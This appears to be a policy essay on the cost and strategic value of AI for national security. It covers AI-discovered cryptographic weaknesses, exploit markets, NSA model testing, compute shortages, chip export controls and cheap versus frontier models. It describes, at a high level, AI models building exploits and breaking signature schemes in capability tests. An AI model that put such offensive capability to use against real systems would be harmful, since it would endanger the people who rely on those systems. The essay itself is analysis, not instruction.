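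The two companies have not disclosed what the discoveries cost or their exact timing. They describe the work as part of testing their own models before release, and they mention no government contract or payment in their statement. The public evidence suggests that private companies paid for one of the year's most strategically important AI results without a government buyer.

Buyers on an open market would probably not have paid for the warning, because users of encryption benefit from it whether or not they contributed. Secret buyers might have paid a great deal, since an intelligence service could use such a weakness to read messages and a thief could use it to empty cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who knew about the warning in advance could also have made money from it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that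 week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. These movements are a poor measure of the danger, since investors were also reacting to rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption.

The warning also imposes costs on organisations that had no part in the research. They must find and replace every use of the old methods, and sometimes buy new hardware. They would have had to do most of this anyway because of quantum computers, so the AI discoveries mainly bring the expense forward. If an industry has to spend $10 billion in 2027 instead of 2031, and could have earned 4% a year on the money, the earlier date costs it about $1.5 billion. It also loses the remaining life of any equipment it scraps early. A discovery that took a small part of one company's research budget can therefore force others to spend many times as much.

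### Why a state might pay for delay

If the Axios report is right, the government learned that a large enough computing budget might break widely used encryption, and it asked the companies to stop. A state that cared only about reading its rivals' messages would have offered to pay for the computation, but the United States also depends on encryption for its own banks, companies and agencies, so it could lose more than it gained by breaking it.

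The trade-off can be written as

value of continuing the work = G + W − q × L

where G is the intelligence the state would gain, W is the value of learning about weaknesses in time to repair them, and L is the harm if a hostile state or criminal group gets the method. The probability q covers only the extra risk that the work creates, for instance through theft. It excludes the chance that the rival would have found the method anyway.

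If G is $4 billion, W is $6 billion and L is $100 billion, the work is worth continuing as long as it adds less than ten percentage points to the rival's chance of getting the method. But after the companies have reported a weakness, the government already has most of the warning it needs. If W is only $1 billion for further work, the limit falls to five points. A government could therefore welcome a company's first discovery and still prefer that the company not complete the work.

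Theft is a particular danger in codebreaking because a thief can steal the method of breaking encryption without needing the model that found it. Someone who steals an expensive model still has to pay to run it on each task, but someone who steals the method avoids that cost too. A search that took billions of dollars of computation might produce a method that fits in a short document. Sabin and Olson point out that any such method would immediately become a prime target for foreign spies.

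Delay has value because the harm shrinks as organisations replace their old cryptography. Suppose L falls evenly from $100 billion to zero over five years. Keeping the method from a rival for another six months would then reduce the eventual damage by $10 billion. The delay would not protect messages the rival has already recorded, except those that lose their value in the meantime.

Goldwasser objects that a pause by American companies may not delay anyone else. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a capable third laboratory could too. The best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity tests in 2026. The laboratories made these discoveries with unreleased models, so others might need longer, but the delay may still be much shorter than the time many organisations need.

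Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. A pause of a few months would cover much of that work. But a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, to protect their most valuable systems, and until 2035 to finish, Matishak and Martin report. A state that relied on a pause to protect those systems would have to keep every capable laboratory in the world paused for at least three years.

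High cost could provide some of this protection without any agreement. If an attack needed $10 billion of computation and the cost fell tenfold a year, it would take two years to reach $100 million. If the cost fell 3.4-fold a year, it would take nearly four. Criminals and poorer states would have to wait at least that long, unless they stole the method or a cheaper approach appeared. A rival government that could afford $10 billion would not have to wait. A state with a lot to protect is therefore safer when an attack is expensive, and falling inference costs increase its risk until it has repaired its systems.

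The HAWK attack and the December discoveries complicate the idea that a state will pay more than a company for an important result. Both had consequences that no market would have rewarded, but the government does not seem to have bought either one. After the December discoveries, it may have cared more about there being no further results than about having the results themselves.

### What a software flaw costs to find, buy and repair

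Most attacks on computers exploit flaws in ordinary software, and there is an established market for these flaws. Brokers and intelligence agencies buy them in secret. Many software companies run bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws so that the company can repair them. The public prices are scattered and mostly old, but they can be compared with recent AI costs.

| What the money bought | Price or cost |
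|---|---|
| A working attack built by GLM-5.3 from a published Firefox repair (2026) | about $1,000 |
| A high bounty from Microsoft (mid-2010s) | $100,000 |
| The attack on HAWK by Mythos Preview (2026) | about $100,000 |
| The FBI's access to the San Bernardino iPhone (2016) | $900,000 |

The attacks that AI can produce for $1,000 differ from those that governments buy for hundreds of times as much. The $1,000 excludes the cost of discovering the flaws, and an attack built from a published repair stops working once users install the repair, which might take only days. Part of the FBI's $900,000 probably paid for the vendor's silence.

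A fairer comparison includes failed searches. Someone with a 10% chance of finding a suitable flaw should spend no more than $10,000 searching for it if the bounty is $100,000. If a buyer will pay $900,000, the limit rises to $90,000. A search as expensive as the one for HAWK would break even on the bounty only if success were certain, but at the FBI's price it would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 11%. The secret market can therefore support searches that a bounty programme cannot.

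A government that pays the higher price for a flaw may want to keep it open, whereas a bounty programme pays to get it fixed. If expensive AI searches are profitable only for people who sell to spies, more computing power will not make everyone safer. A state could correct this by adding its own money to bounties. Raising a $100,000 reward for flaws in essential software to $1 million would pay finders slightly more for reporting them than the FBI paid in 2016.

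Companies have also searched extensively for software flaws to fix, without waiting for higher rewards, as the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview did. Many of them run the software themselves, so they gained directly from making it safer. A bank that expects a breach to cost it $50 million can justify spending $100,000 on a search that lowers the probability of a breach by more than 0.2 percentage points.

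Cheaper discovery should also change what buyers pay for software flaws. A buyer will not pay a broker $900,000 if a $20,000 AI search would probably find something equivalent. Prices should fall first for flaws that models find easily, and stay high for those that require rare equipment or knowledge of a secret system. Defenders using the same models will also fix more of the easy flaws, so the flaws an attacker buys may stay usable for less time. An intelligence agency's total spending could therefore rise or fall.

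Repairing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Anthropic's July report says that language models find so many bugs that the people who sort, confirm and fix them struggle to keep up. Someone has to decide whether each reported flaw is real and how serious it is before anyone can write or install a fix. The person who found the flaw usually pays for none of this work.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in hospital software for $1,000. The developer spends $5,000 writing and testing the repair, and 2,000 hospitals each spend $500 installing it. The total is just over $1 million, and discovery is about 0.1% of it. The repair may well be worth the money, but halving the price of inference would save only $500.

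An attacker does not have to pay for repairs and may need only one unrepaired flaw in one hospital, so cheaper inference lowers an attacker's costs much more than a defender's. If the software's maintainers can repair only 100 flaws a month and the model finds 1,000, spending more on discovery does not make anyone safer and creates a longer list of open flaws that somebody could steal. A defence ministry in that position would do better to pay for maintainers and updates than for a stronger model.

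The weakness in HAWK was unusually cheap to fix because the model found it before anyone had built products around the scheme, so the repair consisted mainly of withdrawing it. The December discoveries are at the expensive end because the affected methods are in use worldwide. The total cost can depend more on how early a flaw is found than on the price of the model that finds it.

### What the NSA spends on testing models

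Testing is the largest reported expense in this field. A September 2026 news report, relying on two anonymous sources, said that the NSA was spending billions of dollars in a year on testing AI models, and that computing was the largest item. The report gave no total, so outsiders cannot work out the cost of a test or compare this budget with others. The spending may also include hardware that the agency will use for other purposes.

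Other evidence shows that American intelligence agencies want far more computing than they have. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a shortage of chips had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest models on classified networks. The Next Web reported that the White House had approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion for classified data centres. It also reported that the NSA lacked the chips to run an alternative to an Anthropic model, so the White House let the agency keep using it even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security threat. These reports make a budget in the billions more believable, but they do not confirm it, and the $9 billion is not a testing budget.

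The NSA's formal role in testing is public. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The programme is voluntary, and the official did not say which companies had joined. "Access" could mean sending questions to a company's servers or running a copy of the model on the agency's own chips. Running a copy costs the government much more, but it keeps the questions secret from the company.

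Developers already test their own models, and the December discoveries show that they may report alarming results without being paid to. A government still has reasons to run its own tests, because a company cannot measure how a model would perform against a classified system the company has never seen, and it has an interest in how the public and regulators view the result. The NSA may want to know whether a model could break into American military networks, but no commercial customer will pay for that information, and the agency would not let anyone sell it.

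Testing can also produce the capability it is meant to measure. If a model can find flaws in a foreign operating system, the tester ends up with a list of those flaws. Tests of unreleased models uncovered the December weaknesses in this way. Defense One (2026) reported in May, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had been testing Mythos, the model that later weakened HAWK. Part of a large testing budget could therefore pay for intelligence work, and an outsider could not tell how much.

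The reported "billions" means at least two billion dollars, which would pay for 20,000 projects the size of the HAWK attack, or about 55 a day for a year. If each result took two researchers a month to check, as the AES attack did, the agency would need more than 3,300 people working full-time for that year. The money more likely goes on buying hardware, repeating many smaller tests on each new model, or both. A budget of this size does not show that single tasks are expensive, because even quite cheap tasks cost billions if an agency runs enough of them.

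Secrecy makes the results less useful to everyone else. If the government publishes a test showing that a model can attack hospital software, hospitals can prepare. Senator Budd wrote his letter in response to reports that the administration had told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. Classified tests can still inform the military and support government limits on a model's release, but hospitals and foreign allies that never see the results can't use them to prepare. But publishing a precise account of a dangerous ability may help an attacker choose a model.

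A test that finds no dangerous ability can also be worth paying for, since it may spare the government an expensive precaution. But its value depends on how hard the testers tried. In Anthropic's first attempts on AES, the model produced messages saying that the cipher was too well studied for it to find anything. The researcher wrote a few sentences prompting it to look for new ideas, and the improved attack followed within about a week. An agency that stopped after the first runs would have spent a small fraction of the money and recorded the model as harmless on this task.

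## When quantity matters more than peak ability

Cost limits a state's use of expensive models when the value of the work depends on the number of tasks completed. Armies and intelligence services do a lot of this kind of work. A government can easily pay $100,000 for one attack on a signature scheme, but it can't afford to run an expensive model on everything its agencies read, write and defend.

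### A task done once and a task done constantly

A hypothetical intelligence service collects 10 million messages a day and wants a model to read them all. At $20 a message, the bill is $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year, which is nearly all of the US National Intelligence Program's 2024 budget of $76.5 billion. At 2 cents a message, the bill is $73 million a year. If the service had only one message to read, the difference in price would hardly matter.

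The decision rule gives the same result. If one message in 100,000 is important, the service reads an average of 100,000 messages to find each one. At $20 per message read, the search is worthwhile only if an important message is worth more than $2 million on average. At 2 cents, the threshold is $2,000.

Many security tasks are like reading messages. Someone has to watch a network for intruders every second, translate intercepted calls as they arrive and check each software update before installing it. The NSA wants AI for this kind of work. Its cybersecurity chief said the tools can speed up searches of large data sets that take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*).

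Waiting for costs to fall is a slow solution. A $20 task becomes a 2-cent task in three years if costs fall tenfold a year, but takes more than five and a half years if they fall 3.4-fold a year. Until then, the service has to decide which messages to send to the better model.

### Sorting with a cheap model

The usual solution is to let a cheap model read everything and pass only the difficult or suspicious cases to an expensive one. If N is the number of messages, c the cheap model's cost per message, C the expensive model's cost and f the share passed on, then

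total cost = N × (c + f × C)

With c at 2 cents and C at $20, the second term is larger than the first once the cheap model passes on more than one message in a thousand. The saving therefore depends mostly on how few messages the cheap model passes on.

A selective filter misses some important messages. Suppose 100 of the day's 10 million messages are important, and the expensive model identifies every important message it receives. The cheap model can be set to pass on few messages or many.

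| Share sent to the expensive model | Cost per year | Important messages found per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8 billion | 90 |
| 10% | $7.4 billion | 99 |
| All, with no sorting | $73 billion | 100 |

Raising the share of messages sent to the expensive model from 1% to 10% costs another $18 million a day and finds nine more important messages, at $2 million each. Finding the last one costs about $180 million a day. Most services would stop well before that and accept missing some important messages. A better expensive model would not find them, because it never receives the messages the cheap model discards.

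The service will also struggle to find out what it is missing. With the strict setting, about one in a million discarded messages is important, so if the expensive model rechecked 1,000 random discarded messages a day, it would find an important one about every two years and nine months. Planting test messages whose importance the service already knows is a better check, though these may not resemble what a real enemy writes. An enemy who learns what the cheap model misses can also write messages that get past it, and then the 90% success rate no longer holds for the messages that matter most.

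### Why money may not buy capacity quickly

A government that decides the work is worth $73 billion a year still needs chips to do it, and the world's supply in any given month is nearly fixed. It can outbid others for existing chips, but making more takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said it was making 99% of the world's AI chips in late 2024, according to *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview with Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and the chip historian Chris Miller. Miller thought that Intel, an established chipmaker with government support, would need another 24 to 36 months just to prove that its new manufacturing process worked.

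The chips then need electricity and a building. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and a utility may need years to supply it. Classified work also needs guarded buildings, staff with security clearances and military networks kept separate from the internet, so a government can't move a top-secret task to whichever commercial data centre has spare chips.

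Even software for ordinary work can take months to approve. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

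Suppliers are trying to shorten these waits. In June, Amazon's cloud business launched a service for contractors' classified work and offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Credits make computing cheaper for an agency, but they give it more capacity only if Amazon has enough chips to provide it.

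The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said of the shortage in September, "We don't have the capacity." He said the whole industry had the same problem, and that the department should match model size to each job to reduce the cost of inference (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The world's best-funded military was therefore planning to use smaller models for part of its work.

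### Two measures of national computing

Pruet and colleagues, in their paper for OpenAI, propose two measures that would show how much useful work a country could do with its chips, and how soon. Counting the chips doesn't show this.

National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. The definition includes quality because the ranking of two countries can depend on it. Suppose country A has 1 million new chips and country B has 3 million older ones.

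| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, tokens per second per chip | 1,000 | 500 |
| Small model, national total | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Large model, tokens per second per chip | 100 | 20 |
| Large model, national total | 100 million | 60 million |

Country B can read more messages with the small model, while country A can do more of the work that requires the large one.

Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is running. A country with a huge commercial industry may have millions of chips but no secure way to put military data on them. Suppose it needs 60 days to make 1 million chips available, while a rival needs two days for 200,000. In a 30-day crisis, the first country gets nothing and the rival gets 5.6 million chip-days of work. Over a year, the first country gets 305 million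 chip-days and the rival gets 73 million.

A government would find it hard to calculate either measure for a foreign country, which has strong reasons to hide its secure data centres. Even its own latency is difficult to know, because it can find out how long mobilisation takes only by trying it. Governments already hold exercises to test how quickly they can move troops, and could hold similar ones for mobilising computing.

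### What a tenfold advantage buys

Pruet and colleagues don't settle whether having ten times an adversary's computing power would speed up discovery decisively, but simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on.

More computing clearly helps with work that divides into separate tasks. For example, a country with ten times the computing can read ten times as many messages. Discovery rarely divides this way. If computation takes half the time needed for a discovery and laboratory work takes the other half, ten times the computing makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. If computation takes 90% of the time, the process becomes 5.3 times as fast. A country with slow laboratories would therefore waste much of its advantage in chips.

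For a single hard problem, the gain from more attempts depends on how likely the country already is to solve it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the overall chance from about 10% to 63%, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds almost nothing.

When planning against an opponent, more computing can produce sudden jumps in advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, which are moves that look attractive until a planner examines enough later consequences. Suppose that each decision has ten possible continuations and a model checks them all. Ten times the computing lets it look one decision further ahead. The extra step helps little in most situations, but it is decisive if the trap lies exactly one step beyond what the opponent can see. Real models don't check every continuation, so the advantage could be larger or smaller.

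The paper suggests that the group that reaches one important threshold first may reach many, because frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing together. It also notes that cheaper methods have advanced very quickly, which helps countries with fewer chips.

### How a chip shortage compounds

A country that starts with fewer chips may fall further behind each year. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim explains that a developer short of chips runs fewer experiments and so learns less about building better models. It also serves fewer users, perhaps 1 million instead of 10 million, and so collects less data and less revenue. With less revenue, it can buy fewer chips for its next model. AI now also helps with the research, and Heim compares having ten times as much computing to having ten times as many AI employees.

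Small differences in growth rates compound. If two countries start with equal computing power, and one's grows 2.5-fold a year while the other's doubles, the second will have about a third as much as the first after five years.

State subsidies can replace some of the missing revenue, as Heim acknowledges. Miller raised another doubt, noting that renting a GPU reportedly cost less in China than in the United States at the time. That is odd for a country short of GPUs, so either the shortage was mild or Chinese demand was weak.

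Two years later, the best Chinese open-weight models were only a few months behind the American frontier, and the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk. If the chip shortage compounded as strongly as Heim's account implies, the gap should have grown. But a chip shortage would show up first in how many copies of a model China can run, and these comparisons measure only the best a model can do on a test.

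### The case for controlling inference chips

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in 2022, though Heim says frontier models hardly figured in the discussion until 2023. In *Ban the H20*, an early 2025 guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala argued that the controls had come to focus on training and neglected the chips China needs to run models. His main example was the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls.

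The H20 calculates much more slowly than the restricted H100, which makes it much worse for training. But a model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's stored record of everything that came before, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Somala reports that GPUs use only about 10% of their calculating power when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster, so it produced up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 on some inference tasks.

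Somala cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20 chips in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Export controls take one or two years to have an effect, because buyers keep using the chips they already have. The delay is longer for inference, where a chip one generation old still delivers 60–70% of a new one's performance. Somala concluded that the United States should ban the H20 before inference became even more important.

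His argument about efficiency is less convincing. He says DeepSeek's R1 was about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1, so a country with a fifteenth of the hardware and a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency could run twice as much inference. The figure of 27 matches the ratio of the models' list prices, $60 and $2.19 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's price included whatever margin it charged. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters, so American companies could run the same model on their larger supply of chips.

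Some of his other evidence weakens the case for a ban. China had stockpiled older chips that were still good for inference, and Huawei was increasing production of its own chips. Many Chinese data centres held scattered groups of GPUs that were poorly suited to training but adequate for inference. A ban would have slowed the growth of China's capacity without removing what it already had.

American export policy has been inconsistent. In late 2024 the government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Heim considers more important for running models than for training them. In April 2025 it required licences to export the H20, and a few months later it agreed to grant them.

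Controls on inference chips mainly limit how many tasks a rival can complete. A country with a fifteenth of the chips could read only 670,000 messages a day where an unrestricted country reads 10 million, but it could still run a project like the $100,000 attack on HAWK. Governments therefore have good reason to restrict these chips if they want to slow a rival's economy or mass surveillance, but the restrictions offer little protection against a few expensive codebreaking tasks.

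### Countries that import their models

Most countries train no frontier models. According to Leicht's essay *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3, many European policymakers were comfortable with that. They expected to download free models or buy access at competitive prices, and to profit from using them well.

Leicht argues that inference scaling makes this plan unworkable. If good answers need a lot of computation, a country without large data centres can't get them from a downloaded model, because it can't run the model at sufficient scale. It has to use someone else's data centre, and the owner or the owner's government can cut it off. A country that depends on imported oil can stockpile it for an emergency, but Leicht points out that there are no "strategic intelligence reserves", and he concludes that a country is either sovereign or not.

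The first part of this is right for high-volume work. A ministry that uses a foreign service to process a million documents a day would have to stop processing them the day it lost access, and it could not replace the service quickly, for the same reasons that delay everyone else.

But dependence is a matter of degree. A country can't store answers to questions that haven't come up yet, but it can stockpile chips, and it keeps the results of finished work, such as repaired software. Even a modest data centre can complete a short list of expensive tasks. As costs fall, the same data centre can also run, at scale, abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. Leicht himself expects costs to fall enough to spread these abilities widely. A country with 10,000 chips and a good open-weight model is therefore in a much stronger position than one with neither, although it would still lack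 the newest abilities in a crisis.

Owning data centres doesn't remove dependence on a model's developer either. In February 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracting after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Anthropic's models had been the first on the military's classified networks. Although the United States has more AI computing than any other country, its military had to find a new supplier.

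### Why adoption may matter more than the frontier

Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States had more than five million GPUs for AI early in 2026. Running the most sophisticated reasoning models, these GPUs could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They concede that nobody had yet found a way to turn so much output into a fundamental change in national power, either because the models were not good enough or because people had not learned how to use them.

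In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the winners of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, often over decades. Such technologies, like electricity, have uses throughout an economy. His account differs from the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools across many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

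On this view, a country that puts the second-best model into every factory and office may gain more than one that keeps the best model in a few laboratories. The theory is about economic power over decades, which has often led to military power. It applies poorly, however, to a codebreaking method, which is useful as soon as one agency has it.

Michael Horowitz, who also studies international politics, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required less change in how most forces fought. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new kind of navy. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their fleets around them.

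Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point about AI in an interview with Pruet and colleagues. He thought its effect on the military would depend mainly on "the assimilation process", and he compared a force that can't absorb the technology to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another interviewee blamed a "visceral belief gap", meaning that officials had the information about AI but didn't believe it because they hadn't used the technology enough.

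American experience in 2026 supports Horowitz's distinction. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025. The following September, a senior official told a DefenseScoop conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day, according to Harper. Only about 80,000 had been using generative AI when the administration took office. Another official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Either figure shows that a huge organisation can adopt AI quickly when the tool resembles office software and units don't have to reorganise to use it.

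These counts don't measure what the military gained, since much of the use is for back-office work, but they show how quickly costs can grow. If 500,000 people each gave a model 50 tasks a day for 250 working days, the total would be 6.25 billion tasks a year. Those tasks would cost $125 million at 2 cents each, or $125 billion at $20 each.

The military has adopted AI further in combat and intelligence than its office work might suggest. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Harper reported that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven. The military can therefore build a frontier model into its operations, but the model then becomes hard to replace. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI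 work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Even on that schedule, the change would take about eight months. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, although the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.

Old equipment and staffing are also obstacles. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports a warning from the general in charge of defending those networks. The NSA is planning to reorganise around AI. Paul Nakasone, its former director, thought the change was probably necessary but said its success would depend on execution and on a workforce with many people near retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably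 needed'*). In a June memo, the White House told security agencies to move faster on AI and directed the FBI and the office of the Director of National Intelligence to build closer relationships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). A month later, Lackey argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that money was an obstacle too.

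Adoption limits what a military can do with AI across thousands of units, but it matters much less for a task that a handful of people can complete. The attack on HAWK, for instance, did not require a large organisation to change how it worked.

### Amazon's Ergo and the "good enough" model

If quantity matters most, a state might do better with a cheaper model that is nearly as good. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released one candidate, Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A ministry can run it on its own chips inside a secure network without sending anything to Amazon.

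Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests. The AI SWE test uses software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and the company kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (software tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| DeepSWE (public programming test) | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 21.3% | 61.2% |
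| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 20.5% | 60.1% |

Ergo averaged $1.41 a task on AI SWE, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon ran most of the tests itself and has a product to sell, but it also published several results that make Ergo look much weaker than Opus.

The cheaper model also does not always cost a tenth as much. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Ergo and Opus the same podcast transcript to process. Ergo cost between a fifth and a third as much as Opus and found 20 working links, while Opus found 32. One run by one programmer is weak evidence, but it shows that the saving can vary with the job.

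The Rundown AI suggests that retries and human review could shrink Ergo's advantage. Dividing each model's cost by its success rate on AI SWE gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and about $16.50 for Opus. If a person has to check every attempt, Opus becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $40, which might be half an hour of an engineer's time. Ergo is therefore much the better choice where software can check the result automatically, but Opus may cost less where an expert has to read every line.

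Ergo's 20-point lower success rate matters little for security tasks with many interchangeable targets. Suppose an agency wants to find flaws in as many enemy systems as possible, and the success rates on AI SWE apply. For about $1,400, Opus could attempt 100 systems and succeed on 85, while Ergo could attempt 1,000 and succeed on about 650. For the same reason, Ergo is the better choice for translating routine documents or updating old software, as long as the agency can catch the errors cheaply.

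A defender has to fix every flaw, so it cares more about a model's failures. If 100 flaws need repair, Ergo would leave about 35 and Opus about 15. The defender can give all 100 to Ergo first and pass its failures to Opus, for about $630 instead of the $1,410 it would spend using Opus alone. If the models failed on unrelated problems, only about five flaws would remain. In practice, both will tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the number could be closer to 15. This method also depends on tests that can detect failed repairs.

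The gap between Ergo and Opus matters most when there is only one chance. A failed break-in, for example, may alert the enemy, who then closes the way in. For a single attempt, Opus costs about $13 more than Ergo and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so it is worth using when success is worth more than about $64. If an operation had five steps, each with the same chance of success as a task on AI SWE, Ergo would complete all five 12% of the time and Opus 45%.

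Unnoticed mistakes are just as serious. An analyst who relies on a wrong summary of an enemy's intentions gets no warning, and running the cheap model again may repeat the mistake. Amazon's results suggest a gap of about 40 points on long or scientific tasks, so a weapons laboratory or a codebreaking team would have much less reason to accept Ergo than an office that processes forms.

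## How security and competitiveness goals differ from commercial return

The model a country should pay for depends on what it wants to achieve. A cheap model like Ergo may suit its offices, while a stronger one may suit its codebreakers. The developer of either model wants customers who will pay more than it costs to serve them. One purchase can satisfy all of these aims, but a government that confuses them will sometimes buy a model that doesn't meet its needs or block a sale it should have allowed.

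### Three goals compared

| | Commercial return | Competitiveness | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose gain counts | Investors | A country's firms, workers and industries | The state and everyone it protects |
| Absolute or relative gain | Mostly absolute | Both | Often relative |
| Time horizon | Months to several years | Years to decades | Days in a crisis, decades for some secrets |
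| Tolerable failure | Losses that investors will fund | The collapse of individual firms | Failed research, but not failure in use |
| Openness | Wide sales, secret methods | Wide use at home, wide sales abroad | Restriction of whatever helps a rival |
| Success | Revenue that exceeds spending | Markets and productivity held against rivals | Attacks prevented and freedom to act |

A sale can be profitable for a developer but harm its country's competitiveness or security. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to foreign carmakers for $1 billion a year and spends $400 million running it, making a profit of $600 million. The foreign carmakers become more productive and take $900 million a year in profit from American ones, so American industry as a whole is $300 million worse off. If the model helped a hostile navy build ships faster, a defence official would have reason to oppose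 the sale even if American carmakers lost nothing.

A state can also depend on a company that is failing commercially. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) describes Avtex, an American textile company that announced in the late 1980s that it was closing because of foreign competition. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre that the military needed for missiles and rockets, and existing stocks would have run out before anyone could approve a substitute. Officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. By contrast, CNAS recounts that OpenAI's video app Sora cost more to run than it could earn. Sora's failure left no comparable gap in the country's defences.

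The goals also differ in timescale. According to CNAS, a new closed model usually has only a few months to earn money before a better model, or a free one of similar ability, appears. Investors accept this because they expect later models to be profitable. Documents prepared for Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings projected that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Competitiveness can take longer because a general-purpose technology may need decades to spread through an economy. Security has no single timescale because it involves both responding to sudden crises and protecting secrets that must be kept for decades.

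In security work, how much failure is tolerable depends on the task. An agency may be willing to pay for a model that breaks a code once in ten attempts, but an air-defence unit could not use one that misidentifies one aircraft in ten. For national competitiveness, an AI company's bankruptcy may do little harm if its engineers and customers move to another firm in the same country, even though its investors lose everything.

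### Selling widely or holding back

Security and competitiveness conflict most directly over foreign sales. A country gains market share by selling its technology to as many buyers as possible, but it protects a lead by keeping that technology from rivals and from anyone who might pass it on to them.

CNAS describes how these goals conflict in chip exports. American companies want to sell wherever demand is growing, but data centres abroad could help other countries build AI industries that challenge the American position. However, if the United States keeps too much of its technology at home, those countries may build on Chinese equipment instead, as many did when Huawei came to dominate the supply of 5G equipment. America would then lose both sales and the chance to attach conditions, such as security standards or limits on Chinese access.

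When a government delays foreign sales of a frontier model, the lost revenue can last much longer than the benefit. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead, and a foreign government is choosing a supplier for a market worth $5 billion a year. If the developers sell immediately, they win 60% of it. If their own government makes them wait six months, customers start building on a rival's products and the developers win only 40%. Customers are slow to replace a system they depend on, so the loss of 20 percentage points might last ten years and cost the developers $10 billion in revenue. The delay is more likely to be worth that much if it brings a lasting benefit, such as time to repair important software.

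A single dominant domestic AI company might give a country its best chance of winning foreign markets, but CNAS warns that the government could lose the power to protect its security interests if that company became too big to fail. Having many suppliers avoids this risk but would make it harder for officials to control access to dangerous models.

### Ding and Dafoe's test for strategic assets

Officials often call an industry "strategic" without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe propose a test for when a technology or good needs attention from the highest levels of the state:

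strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

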